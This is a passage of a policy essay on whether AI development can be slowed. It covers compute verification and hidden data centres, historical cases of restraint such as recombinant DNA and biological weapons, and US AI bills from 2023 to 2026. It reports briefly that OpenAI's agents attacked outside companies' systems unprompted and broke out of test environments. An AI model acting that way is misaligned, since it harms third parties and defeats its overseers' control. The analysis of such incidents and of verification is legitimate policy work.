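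They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one worked, which was to vary the amount of work in each step enormously. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of the runs. In small tests, training this way also took roughly two to four times as much computing power to reach the same result. In the prisoner's dilemma with a penalty, if the chance of detection is 87 percent, a punishment of about 1.7 is enough to produce the expected penalty of 1.5.

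These figures come from simulated data centres, and real ones may be messier. Other machinery with a similar cycle can also set off the alarm. Over a day of readings the false alarm rate was 0.1 percent, so inspectors who tested 100 honest data centres every day would get about 37 false alarms a year. If governments distrusted each other, each one could become a crisis unless inspectors could follow it up quickly. It is also unclear how well a meter would detect reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does when serving customers.

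Earlier methods had mostly been tested under easier conditions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy where operators cooperated, but that nobody had systematically tested it against operators who disguised their work. Kimpson and colleagues cite a method based on readings from the chips. Its accuracy fell from 98 percent to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads.

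Engineers are starting to build some of this equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world in a form that both sides could trust. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on one rack of chips, in which the company records network traffic and reruns parts of the work to check it. The startup Lucid Computing is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its failures and successes. Amodo sells verification hardware, so it has a reason to be optimistic, and its one-rack pilot is far smaller than a data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

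### Finding hidden ones

Inspectors can use power meters only in buildings they know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how small a data centre must be for outsiders to miss it, measuring size in equivalents of the H100, a common AI chip. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

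Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody tried to conceal them. If someone did, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study that used public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Whether this is good enough depends on the limit. An H100 can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so we can estimate how long a hidden site would take to break a cap:

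| Chips in hidden site | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 79 years |

A cap of 10^26 operations on training runs, the threshold in the Biden administration's 2023 order, would be fairly hard to break in secret. Breaking it within a year would require a site large enough for satellites to have a good chance of spotting it. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24, which the hardware in one shipping container could exceed in ten months. Governments have a reason to prefer the lower cap, because the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling. Even at the slow end of the range that Barnett cites,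 it would fall by a factor of 243 over Harack and colleagues' five years of preparation.

With a low cap, governments would have to rely on tracking every chip from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten agree with Barnett that this is possible while so few companies make the chips. Only three make the specialised memory. Chips already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. The number of chips that someone might hide grows each year that governments put off tracking.

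Deterring violations also requires a way to punish them, and no court can fine the United States or China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, suggests that Washington threaten to restrict trade to bring China into a mutual agreement, but warns that China will not accept one that leaves it permanently in second place. Countries could jointly refuse to sell chips to violators, but Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be hard to stop a member from later abandoning such an arrangement.

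Chinese and Western researchers have at least begun to work together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses three approaches the two countries might use and reports that some are much further along than others. The paper came out in November, two months after Beijing publicly rejected a slowdown.

### Technologies that people did not pursue

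Game theory can show that restraint is possible, but not that it happens. An essay in Quillette (2026) lists "inevitable proliferation" and "deployment without reversal" among the recurring features of technology, which it describes as conjectures that have survived scrutiny, not laws. If nobody had ever held back from a useful technology, we should be sceptical of any plan to restrain AI, even if power use could be measured accurately.

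*Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022) collects dozens of possible counterexamples to the idea that a technology race cannot be stopped. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons that would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Many people at the time thought some of the technologies on the list were bound to arrive.

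Lists like this have a selection problem. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* aims to collect cases in which someone passed up a valuable technology because of its effects on others. A collection of successes can refute the claim that restraint never happens, but it can't be used to estimate how often restraint fails. Some of the successes may also be misclassified, since a government that drops a weapon because it is useless can appear to have shown restraint. Maas describes a bias in the other direction, in which we may underestimate how many technologies were never built because they are easy to forget. Finding the true rate would require listing tempting technologies before knowing what became of them, and nobody appears to have done this.

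Three well-known cases are still worth examining closely, because each shows a different way of holding back.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues were alarmed, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974, Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

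The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with rules that matched the precautions to the danger of each experiment, while keeping a few experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned the rules into formal guidelines in 1976.

Nobody inspected laboratories during the halt, but no violations are known. Few groups could do the work, they knew one another, and most depended on public grants they could lose. Compliance became harder once there was a valuable result to compete for. In 1977, when several groups were racing to copy the insulin gene, a team in San Francisco used a carrier for DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified, and later destroyed the results.

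Scientists gave up very little. Most genetic research continued, and by 1978 bacteria were producing human insulin. The danger also turned out to be smaller than many had feared, and James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. So the episode is evidence that researchers can stop their work, but it isn't evidence that they were right to stop in this case.

In both the 2023 pause letter and Berg's, experts warned about their own field before any disaster and asked for a short, voluntary halt. But Berg's group asked for much less, and a conference was already planned to decide what would follow. Altman complained that the 2023 letter left this open. The larger difference is that in 1974 almost no company earned anything from recombinant DNA, so nobody had to give up revenue or break a contract. AI research was in a similar position in about 2012, but today's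 frontier developers are more like the San Francisco team.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and the country destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Nearly every country has now joined.

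The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government helped negotiate the ban, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned much more when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992. Negotiators later spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets.

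We would expect such cheating in a prisoner's dilemma with no penalty for it. Mistaken beliefs also played a part. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had been sure the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in late 1991, when he toured American sites and found no weapons programme. If other Soviet officials shared his suspicion, inspections might have helped by making cheating riskier and by showing that the other side had stopped.

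The United States gave up little when it ended its biological weapons programme, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germs are hard to aim and slow to act. It would have to give up far more to stop developing AI, which could bring both military power and enormous revenue. The history is discouraging in that respect, because the Soviet Union cheated even to keep a weapon of doubtful value.

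The comparison with biological weapons is more hopeful on verification. A weapons laboratory can look just like a vaccine factory, while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of rare chips and as much electricity as a town. This difference will shrink as training gets cheaper. If a dangerous model ever needs only a shipping container of chips, inspectors will face much the same problem as they would have with biological weapons in 1975.

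### Cloning and editing human embryos

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Within weeks, President Bill Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked private laboratories to refrain from it too. Many countries have since made human cloning a crime, though the United States has no federal law that expressly forbids it. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, even though Chinese researchers cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018.

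Restraint on editing the genes of human embryos, which passes the changes on to later generations, has been less complete. In 2015, an international meeting of scientists declared it irresponsible to create edited babies until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. The 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

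Governments enforce these limits mainly by licensing clinics and through hospital ethics committees. Neither stopped He Jiankui, who had forged his ethical approval, according to Chinese investigators. The authorities learned what he had done only after the girls were born. But his punishment probably deterred others, and few scientists concluded that they might as well do the same because he already had.

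Cloning and embryo editing offer fairly little to the people who might want them. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts, and parents can usually avoid passing on a serious inherited disease by screening embryos. No country expects human cloning to give its neighbour a military advantage. Dafoe's theory predicts pressure to adopt technologies that help in trade or war, so the long restraint on cloning and embryo editing does not count against it. That restraint is also weak evidence about whether anyone could restrain AI, which is much more like the technologies his theory describes.

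### Who would have gained

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists biological weapons and human genetic engineering among cases the group has not investigated. The group has studied three others in depth, all with much more at stake. Korzekwa (2023) draws lessons from them in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* Cooling the planet by dispersing particles in the upper atmosphere might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. Several countries have given up or restricted nuclear power, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, companies could probably have had vaccines more than a month sooner by deliberately infecting volunteers, but none did so until several vaccines had been approved.

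These cases are counterexamples to the claim that people always pursue a valuable technology. Italy banned nuclear power when it already had working plants, so deployment can sometimes be reversed too. But Korzekwa sees a serious weakness in the comparison with AI, because the benefits of the abandoned technologies would mostly have gone to the public. No company could have charged the world for a cooler climate, for example, whereas the companies that would have to hold back on AI are the ones that earn the revenue from it. Maas adds that some of the technologies governments abandoned would have taken many years to build, with nothing to sell in the meantime, while AI companies can sell each new model.

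Korzekwa found that strong social norms, backed by regulation, accounted for much of the restraint in all three cases. Such norms can last for decades and then give way quickly. Most climate scientists avoided research on cooling the planet until 2006, when the editor of a leading journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. Their restraint had depended partly on each scientist expecting the others to hold back, as in a trust dilemma.

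He also worried in 2023 that regulators could not tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine, whereas anyone can see a nuclear power station going up. Kimpson and colleagues' meter might now distinguish training from serving customers, at least in a simulation. It does not address his other worry, that a single sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger everyone, whereas He Jiankui's breach affected a handful of children. In that case, limits that worked as well as those on nuclear power would still not be enough. A country that prevents most nuclear plants removes most of the danger, because two plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one.

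## Which limits on AI reached lawmakers between 2023 and 2026, and why

For more than three years after the 2023 pause letter, members of Congress discussed how to license and test AI but said little about how fast its capabilities should grow. On 2 December 2026, three members of the House published a draft bill that would let a federal agency limit that growth. Each of the three explanations for why officials had passed over the stronger limits implies a different way such a change would come about.

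If talk of inevitability was what kept limits on AI from being debated, we would expect that talk to have changed before the proposals did, and any limit that prominent people still called impossible to have stayed out of serious discussion.

If competition was the obstacle, we would expect lawmakers to have delayed the stronger limits until verification or relations with China improved, while going ahead with measures that one country can take alone, such as testing.

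If officials had rejected limits on their merits, interest should have revived when the merits changed, for example because AI had become more dangerous. New proposals should also have avoided the faults people found in the old ones. In 2023, for instance, Altman objected to a six-month pause because nobody had said what companies should do afterward.

### From the pause letter to a ban bill

The March 2023 letter came up at a Senate hearing within two months, and the senators there mostly dismissed it. Later that year, Blumenthal and Hawley drew up a framework for licensing and oversight. In September 2025 they introduced a bill that would have barred companies from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The bill's limits on release were fairly strict, but a company could have obeyed them and still trained models as fast as it liked.

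State legislators went further than Congress, though their bills also dealt mainly with disclosure and testing. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A milder California law, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, took effect in January 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

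In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second call, this time to prohibit building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but not the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Sanders again urged a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December.

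So the two strongest options reached Congress in a bill before a slowdown did. This counts against the view that belief in inevitability kept them from being mentioned at all, but a bill by two members is weak evidence that Congress was considering a ban. When Hashim and colleagues surveyed the field on 4 December, they counted "three serious frontier AI bills" and did not include this one. They also described a different bill as the first to deal directly with the pace of AI, although Sanders and Casar had proposed their ban three months earlier. They may have judged, probably correctly, that the ban has no chance of passing. Still, specialists use such judgments to decide which proposals deserve attention, and readers of the survey would not learn that the ban existed.

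### An option to slow down

AI companies changed their public position in June 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, reported that the company's AI model, Claude, was doing a growing share of the work of building its successors. It said the end point, AI that designs and trains the next model without people, was "not inevitable", and that what happened next would depend partly on "what we choose to do". It also said it would be good to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development.

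Anthropic said it would stop only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). The company cited arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Anthropic still made the competitive claim that one company could not usefully stop alone, but it now described a joint stop as something governments might arrange.

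Observers disagreed about what Anthropic had asked for. The Internet Governance Project, which opposes a pause, replied with the post *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). The campaign group ControlAI, which wants an international ban on superintelligence, titled its response *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, and it was right on this point. Somebody would have to build the option to pause, and having it would not commit anyone to using it. When CNN asked Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark whether the company wanted the industry to slow down, he answered that it had built powerful technology and "We're going to keep building it."

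On 10 June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. He did not ask for a slowdown that month, though he said governments might need more aggressive rules later.

### Why staff signed a statement about "pacing"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI research done by AI could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,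 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories were a small minority of the companies' staff. An early count, which used LinkedIn to estimate each company's headcount, put them at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. But many were senior, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reproduced these figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) and attributed the support to what the letter requested and how it was worded. The drafters asked for preparation without saying that anyone should slow down yet. They chose "pacing" over "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown", which people associated with earlier campaigns, and avoided describing the worst dangers explicitly. Someone who doubted that AI might cause human extinction, or thought it too early to act,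 could therefore still sign. Mowshowitz thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures.

His explanation is plausible, though nobody tested another wording. It also fits how signatories and their employers spoke. When a reporter in Congress asked Altman about "deceleration", he replied that he "wouldn't use the word" but that companies had talked about the need to pace AI as models became more capable. Mowshowitz quotes this exchange in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026). He also quotes notes from the same day, according to which Altman said OpenAI had helped work out the statement's language. OpenAI is unlikely to have helped draft a demand that it stop work.

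The word allowed people with very different aims to sign the same statement. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for it would be negligent. All three could support building the tools, but they would probably disagree about when to use them.

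Holding back a stronger demand because others would refuse it is an anticipated reaction, like the silence of the Springdale schoolmen. The drafters gave up less than the schoolmen, however, because they still made a related proposal. Many signatories may also have got exactly what they wanted. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Elsewhere he said he did not think anyone wanted to stop AI now. This was true of most people at the companies, but about half the public supported a pause.

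### What "pacing" leaves out

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, was glad the statement existed but called "pace" a weasel word. Soares thought the signatories should have said that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He also objected to their promise of time for "security measures" and "oversight", because he didn't expect either to restrain an AI that could rapidly improve itself. He thought this language leads readers to think that ordinary engineering will solve the problem.

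Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's sentence was better but thought the drafters were right to leave it out. They disagree partly about tactics. The signatures were worth the vagueness if a mild request makes a stronger one easier to raise later. But a mild request could also replace the stronger one by letting officials feel that they have dealt with the problem.

ControlAI had warned of the second outcome in June, before the staff statement. It argued that Anthropic and OpenAI used vague language to reassure people worried about AI, while telling investors that they would move faster than anyone. It advised readers not to count such statements as wins. It also made two predictions that we can now check: that the companies' actions would change little, and that Amodei, and possibly Altman, might speak out less against people calling for a pause.

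Neither has held up well. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed training a model, a small but real change in behaviour. Amodei had also publicly repeated that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable". But ControlAI was right that the companies would keep working on AI that builds AI.

In October, a month after Amodei had publicly called for slowing down, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to block than it already was. Safety advocates protested, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The episode suggests that a chief executive's public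 statements are a poor guide to what the company's lobbyists ask for.

### Amodei's speed limits

Amodei had opposed a pause for years. Around 2024, according to ControlAI, he called it the "most extreme" version of an "extreme position". In his September 2026 essay, he asked for a slowdown and proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, with government help. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with China. He wrote that this pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

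Karpf noted that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft did too, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dissented and Washington called it a hoax. Nvidia sells the chips that every developer needs, so a general slowdown would probably hurt its business more than it would hurt any one developer's position against its rivals.

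On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay with five principles for legislation. Three concern risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The fourth would limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Parekh, citing Reuters, says the proposed law would set this wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, during which its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work.

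A waiting period limits how many times a year one generation of AI can help build the next, whatever the speed of the research itself:

steps per year ≤ 365 ÷ days of waiting

A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 such steps a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. But if a company produces a better model only every four months, none of these waits would change the number of steps much, and researchers could use the previous model in the meantime. The rule would therefore have little effect at an ordinary pace, but a large one if AI began to improve itself every few weeks. It also wouldn't limit the size of each step.

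The fifth principle covers that gap. In Parekh's account, companies could not train or deploy a model above a certain level of capability without matching gains in safety and security. A company that reached the threshold without those gains would have to stop until it caught up, which could take years if safety research stalled. Amodei calls this pacing, but for that company it would be a pause with a condition for ending it. The condition also addresses Altman's complaint about the 2023 letter, because everyone would know what had to happen before training could resume.

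Amodei still rejects a general stop. He says a pause is infeasible, but the limits he supports would need many of the same measures, including inspectors inside companies and, eventually, an agreement with China. If governments can enforce a threshold that blocks training, they could presumably set it at today's level. His case against doing so has to rest mainly on the benefits of AI and the danger that China would continue.

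Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei observed that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so a six-week delay uses up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year's delay.

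### What reached Congress

The bills grew stronger between June and September 2026. On 4 June, the day of Anthropic's post, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Representatives Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By mid-September, Senate negotiators wanted to give the government power to block unsafe models, though they still planned to override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

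By early December, there were three bills that would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". They rank the SAFE AI Act as the strongest. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

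The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". A bound on growth is a slowdown, and a bound on inputs could include a cap on the computing power used to train a model. The draft would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a dangerous model.

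An agency could decline to use these powers. Under the quoted wording, companies would specify the bounds, so the effect would depend heavily on whether CAISI could reject a loose one. Most of the measures would not take effect until 18 months after the bill became law. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling roughly every four months, the rate Anthropic gave in June, it will grow about 23-fold in that time (2^(18 ÷ 4) ≈ 23).

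*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announced an outline of the bill on 19 November, mentions safety frameworks, incident reports, penalties and emergency powers, but not the limits on growth. The sponsors may have thought that talk of slowing AI would put colleagues off, or they may simply have led with what was easiest to explain.

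The table shows how far each option had got by 4 December 2026.

| Option | Public call | Official discussion | Bill or draft in Congress | Floor vote in Congress | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and testing | Company and expert testimony, May 2023 | Senate hearings, from May 2023 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | None | California, January 2026; New York and Illinois, January 2027 |
| Power to block releases | Altman's call for licensing, May 2023 | Senate hearings, from May 2023 | Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025; MONITOR Act and others, by December 2026 | None | No new law |
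| Slowdown | Staff statement, July 2026; Amodei's essay, September 2026 | White House, September 2026 (dismissed) | SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | None | None |
| Cap | Pachocki's common limits, November 2026 | Little sign of any | SAFE AI Act draft, if "inputs" include computing power | None | None |
| Pause | Open letter, March 2023 | Senate hearings, May and July 2023 | Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | None | None |
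| Prohibition | Joint statement, October 2025 | Sanders's Senate speech, December 2026 | Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | None | None |

All the bills in the table will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. A discussion draft published a month before that date is mainly an attempt to influence the next Congress's work.

The White House has acted faster than Congress and without new legislation. In the summer of 2026, according to Nolan, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. By the end of November, the White House had also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says recommended industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. A White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December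 to hire outside safety auditors. None of this limits how fast companies may train models, but the Anthropic and OpenAI cases make it hard to maintain that no government will hold back an AI company's products.

### Why the change came in 2026

Kingdon's three streams help order the possible causes, because each cause acted at a different point and some came too late to explain the first steps.

Two developments belong to the problem stream, in which officials come to see that something is wrong. The earlier was AI's growing part in AI research. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its own systems in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although the company warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Anthropic also tested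 whether its models could choose a better next step than researchers had in cases where the researchers had taken a wrong turn. The best model of November 2025 did so 51 percent of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64 percent.

The second development came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies' systems without anyone asking them to. OpenAI disclosed the attacks about a week before the staff statement. They came too late to have caused Anthropic's post in June, and the staff statement was probably already well under way, since several companies had to agree on it. But the attacks may have persuaded more people to sign. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that many people became far more alarmed as they learned more about them.

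The attack seems to have mattered more to politicians than the gradual change in research did. Jacobs complained of companies whose models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer cited "recent AI incidents". A legislator can explain a break-in to voters more easily than a chart of how much code an AI writes. The bills also became much stronger between June, before the attack, and September, after it.

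Insiders who changed their minds belong mainly to the policy stream, where specialists decide which ideas are worth developing. Amodei is the most prominent, but Mowshowitz quotes others. One had thought slowing down was pointless, "like slightly delaying a roller coaster", until he saw how much AI agents were speeding up the best safety researchers. He then thought an extra six months might decide the outcome. Mowshowitz had supported preparing for a forced slowdown but considered imposing one premature. The attack convinced him that preparing was much more urgent.

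Senators had relied on company witnesses to tell them what was possible, so a change of mind at the companies should have affected Congress more than the same arguments from campaigners. Beyer mentioned "the growing chorus of warnings from experts". A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter who sometimes speaks to policymakers commented that policymakers know they can't judge these questions themselves, and that public statements by credible people give them cover to consider a wider range of actions. This suggests some officials had held back because they feared looking foolish. Another reader was more sceptical and compared the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little influence on policy despite having built the bomb.

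Insiders changed their minds largely because of what they saw in AI research and then in the July attack, so they were not an independent cause. They warned legislators and proposed measures, such as waiting periods and embedded evaluators, that congressional staff could put into a bill. Campaigners had been refining stronger proposals for years, including the Off Switch that Barnett and Scher described in 2025, but staff seem to have used little of that work.

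In the politics stream, the level of public support for a pause can't explain why Congress changed, because it was about half of Americans in both 2023 and 2026. That support may have made the change safer for politicians once they had another reason to act. Voters may also have come to care more about AI, even though no larger share of them supported a pause.

The elections on 3 November 2026 came too late to have started the shift. By then, Amodei had called for a slowdown, Sanders and Casar had introduced their ban, and Senate negotiators had drafted a power to block models. The SAFE AI Act's outline appeared 16 days after the vote, but its sponsors had presumably been working on it since before the vote. The results may still have encouraged them to publish it and to leave state laws in force. Democrats will control both houses from January, as Parekh notes in a second article, which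 probably matters more for what Congress does in 2027 than for what it considered in 2026.

On this evidence, faster AI-driven research started the change among insiders, and the July attack spread it to politicians. The elections then improved the prospects of bills that already existed or were in preparation. This order rests partly on dates, which can rule out a cause that came too late but can't prove that an earlier event had an effect.

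### How well the predictions held

The merits explanation best predicts when the change came and what form it took. Interest in limits revived after AI had become more dangerous and more useful for safety research, which is when Amodei said it should. The new proposals replaced a fixed six-month stop with waiting periods, conditions for continuing and outside inspectors. Their sponsors in Congress defended them by citing AI's dangers, whereas in 2023 Booker and Blumenthal had talked about whether a pause could happen.

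The explanation that officials weighed options on their merits fits less well with the July request from 1,200 employees, who asked only for tools that would make it possible to slow down later. The usual objections to a pause don't apply to building such tools, which wouldn't waste research time, create a stockpile of unused computing power, or give China a lead. Governments could have funded this work cheaply in 2023, when most frontier developers were American. If the explanation were right, we would expect a senator to have proposed it then. Belief in inevitability would explain the delay, but so would the common habit of putting off precautions until after a scare.

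The prediction from inevitability framing was also partly right. Anthropic described self-improving AI as "not inevitable" in June, and the staff statement followed in July and the pacing clause in December, while the United States and China kept competing. Amodei still called a general stop infeasible, and none of the bills that specialists took seriously included one. But the people who changed how they talked also became more frightened, and their fear might have produced the bills even if their language had not changed. Two members of Congress also proposed a ban, in the Sanders–Casar bill, while most of the industry was calling one impossible.

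According to the competitive claim, strong limits would have to wait for better relations or better verification, and there was some progress on both. During a state visit by China's leader in September, the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote. But the hotline came after Anthropic's post and the staff statement, so it can't explain either, and Beijing dismissed his call for a slowdown that same month. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors nevertheless included a power to slow American companies, and Hashim and colleagues mention no requirement that China slow down first. This counts against the strict version of the claim, that no country would even consider slowing its own developers while a rival raced.

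The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that competition influences which limits reach lawmakers. Every company that spoke in favour of slowing down made a long stop conditional on others joining, and Anthropic's own delay was short. All three serious bills include evaluations and the power to block a dangerous model, measures a country can adopt alone. Congress has not yet voted on any measure that would clearly make the United States lose its lead. Such a vote would be a much harder test of whether competition is decisive.

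We can't tell from one episode which explanation is right, because the main causes arrived within about six months and affected the same people. Between spring and September, Amodei saw AI speeding up his own company's research, learned of the attack, changed his view of the merits and changed how he spoke. Crenson could compare Gary with East Chicago, but we have no second Congress to compare with this one, whether one that saw no attack or one that saw the attack while executives still insisted that nobody could slow AI down.
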